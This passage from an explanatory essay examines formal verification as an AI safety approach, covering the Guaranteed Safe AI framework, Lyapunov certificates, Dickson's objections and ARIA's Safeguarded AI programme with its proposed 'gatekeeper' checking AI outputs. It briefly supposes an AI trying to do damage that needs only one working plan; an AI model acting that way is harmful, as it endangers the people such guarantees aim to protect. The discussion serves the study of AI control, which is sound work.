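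Verifying software had not become easier to the same degree. Ammann wrote that people's ability to check whether AI-written software is correct had not kept pace with its production. Proof effort had historically scaled poorly with the size of a system, and she wrote that AI tooling "stands to change" this, so the improvement was still a hope. In its 2026 call for proposals, her programme asked which security-critical systems teams could verify with current methods.

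For some systems, such as a neural network that must keep a power grid stable, Ammann doubted that a direct proof would ever be practical. She proposed having AI search for a certificate, a mathematical object that implies that the system has the required property and is much easier to check than to find. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to each state of a system, and the number falls at every step until the system reaches the desired state.

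Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation x from its target frequency every second. The function V(x) = x² then falls to a quarter of its value each second, because (x/2)² = x²/4. Checking this equation for all x shows, without any simulation, that the deviation shrinks towards zero. But the certificate covers only the grid that the equation describes. If a power station fails and the deviation no longer halves each second, the certificate no longer shows that the grid is stable.

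### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the most detailed plan for using such proofs. Its 17 authors included Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro, Seshia, Bengio and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. They argued that tests can't rule out failures that the testers missed, and proposed that developers of dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee with three parts.

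The **world model** describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. People can write it by hand, learn it from data or, most ambitiously, prove that it agrees with the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested weighing many theories by how well they fit the data, a more practical version of AIXI's way of predicting. Because nobody can model people both readably and accurately, Dalrymple and colleagues borrowed a method from program verification, in which the model allows each person a set of behaviors and the proof has to hold for all of them. This avoids predicting what people will do, but Seshia's group had already found that if other drivers may do anything, some car can always cause a crash.

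The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. For this, Dalrymple and colleagues took up assistance games and suggested that a proof could show that an AI is "provably beneficial" to the person it plays with. They also listed work on corrigibility, safe interruptibility and the off-switch game as ways to make a system safer without ensuring safety. They took from Seshia's agenda the idea of specifying the behavior of a whole vehicle when nobody can specify its parts.

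The verifier shows that the AI meets the specification in the world model. It can give a proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure or, in weaker versions, an estimate that improves with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues combined ordinary formal verification with Seshia's proposal to divide a proof among components.

Their framework allows for the world model being wrong. If its chance of being wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that bound is about 37%. Yudkowsky used the same arithmetic to argue for proofs, but here a proof doesn't remove the risk because the errors come from the world model.

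Dalrymple and colleagues also answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI trying to do damage needs only one plan that works and can correct it along the way, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might choose.

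### Has anyone specified harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues gave examples that show how the difficulty changes from one task to another:

| Task | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a program into another language | The new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain kinds of security flaw | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Helping people at home | The robot does its chores and no harm comes to anyone | Layouts of homes, kinds of task and limits on the robot |
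| Diagnosing disease | The diagnosis is precise and the treatment effective | The human body and its surroundings |

An engineer could turn the first row into a formal statement, at least for simple programs. The other two rows contain words such as "harm" and "effective", which somebody must define before the verifier can process them.

Dalrymple and colleagues called harm "a vague predicate" because people sometimes disagree about whether someone has been harmed. Even with a definition, proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a very detailed world model. If it recommends a diet, for example, whether the advice is harmful depends on the user's health and on what the user does with it. They considered requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but that would need a reliable way to read a network's beliefs. If an AI optimizes for a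 measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, the substitute may stop tracking harm. Learning the specification from people's behavior is also difficult, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behavior alone doesn't reveal goals.

They did cite formal definitions of harm from 2022, which build on theories of causation, but described them as a partial attempt. Such a definition can specify what it means for an action to harm someone, given a causal model. In an open environment, somebody still has to supply that model and decide what counts as being worse off.

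Ammann's 2026 plan suggested limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would have been if the system had done nothing. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already pointed out that doing nothing can be harmful. Ammann also left the choice of acceptable risks to the people affected and asked social scientists to find fair ways to combine those people's preferences. Her plan therefore left the definition of harm for later. She thought verification might have to aim at consistency instead of correctness in fields such as epidemiology and climate science, where causes are uncertain.

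### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024) that modeling is the real obstacle. He agreed that AI would probably help prove theorems, but saw little evidence that it would soon help with models and specifications.

One of his examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its software was free of certain internal faults, but not that the spacecraft would land. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

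Dickson thought the most serious dangers from AI were even harder to model. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he argued, one would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data about its starting state. Google researchers had mapped a millionth of a human brain in 1,400 terabytes, so a whole brain would take more than a billion. Even with a complete proof about a DNA machine, the owner would still have to show that the machine in the laboratory is the one in the proof.

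Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that such proofs would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He liked the idea of using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

A reply posted with Dickson's essay called it uncharitable because Dalrymple and colleagues had mentioned DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating anyone. The correction is fair, since an engineer can specify that a machine must reject every sequence on a list, and the proof then concerns only the machine. But the list contains only known dangers, like the list Weld and Etzioni gave their softbot, so an AI that designed a new virus could get around it.

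Dickson was also wrong to suggest that the proposals depend on a failure rate of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues accept upper limits on the probability of failure. They cited bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but with better theory the rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dickson answered such comparisons by arguing that structural engineers' models give estimates, not guarantees. The bridges show that a good theory can make a technology much safer without a proof, which is a better argument for modeling than for proving.

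Dickson also argued that proofs about drones or DNA machines would be so valuable that they would already exist if they were practical. This argument is weaker, because expensive labour would also explain their absence. One supporter of formal methods accepted most of his specific points but replied that AI was about to become much better at mathematics. That reply addresses the cost of labour but not Dickson's main objection.

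### ARIA's programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the idea. In November 2023, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs, under the heading Mathematics for Safe AI. The resulting £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

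In April 2025, nine teams received ARIA funding to work on guarantees for bounded applications in areas such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team wanted learning programs to coordinate car batteries, heat pumps and other devices on the power grid. The team's work included writing the safety specifications, because grid operators had not adopted such programs without guarantees.

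In late 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million track to develop AI that could use the programme's tools. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said the programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants. He now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive "by default", without a dedicated team. ARIA moved the money to software for building and checking formal models.

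ARIA then dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Its *Safeguarded AI* page attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected, which refuted the programme's assumption that dangerous AI might not become openly available. Ammann added that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. She took over as director from Dalrymple, who became technical adviser. The new call offered £2.5–3.5 million to each team building verified components and £2–3 million to a team attacking them, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* listing.

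In August 2026, ARIA moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The only reason it gave was "an evolution of our research portfolio". It said the original beliefs still held, the remit continued in full and no active funding was affected. The reorganisation is therefore not evidence that the mathematics had failed.

The earlier cancellations are more informative. If a shortage of capable AI had been the main obstacle, ARIA's new expectations should have brought proofs about physical systems closer. Instead it postponed them and started with software, where a specification such as "nobody gets in without valid credentials" is easy to write. But ARIA never cited the difficulty of specification. It chose cybersecurity because AI was making attacks more dangerous and because verified components, including seL4, had already withstood expert attackers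 on real machines, one of them a crewed helicopter. It also kept funding better proof tools, so it didn't consider the labour problem solved.

Ammann wrote in her plan that, as proving gets easier, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and she set aside part of the programme for helping people write and examine them. An AI can suggest a specification for the dam program and point out if a specification doesn't mention the town downstream, but a person still has to notice if the AI overlooks the town too.
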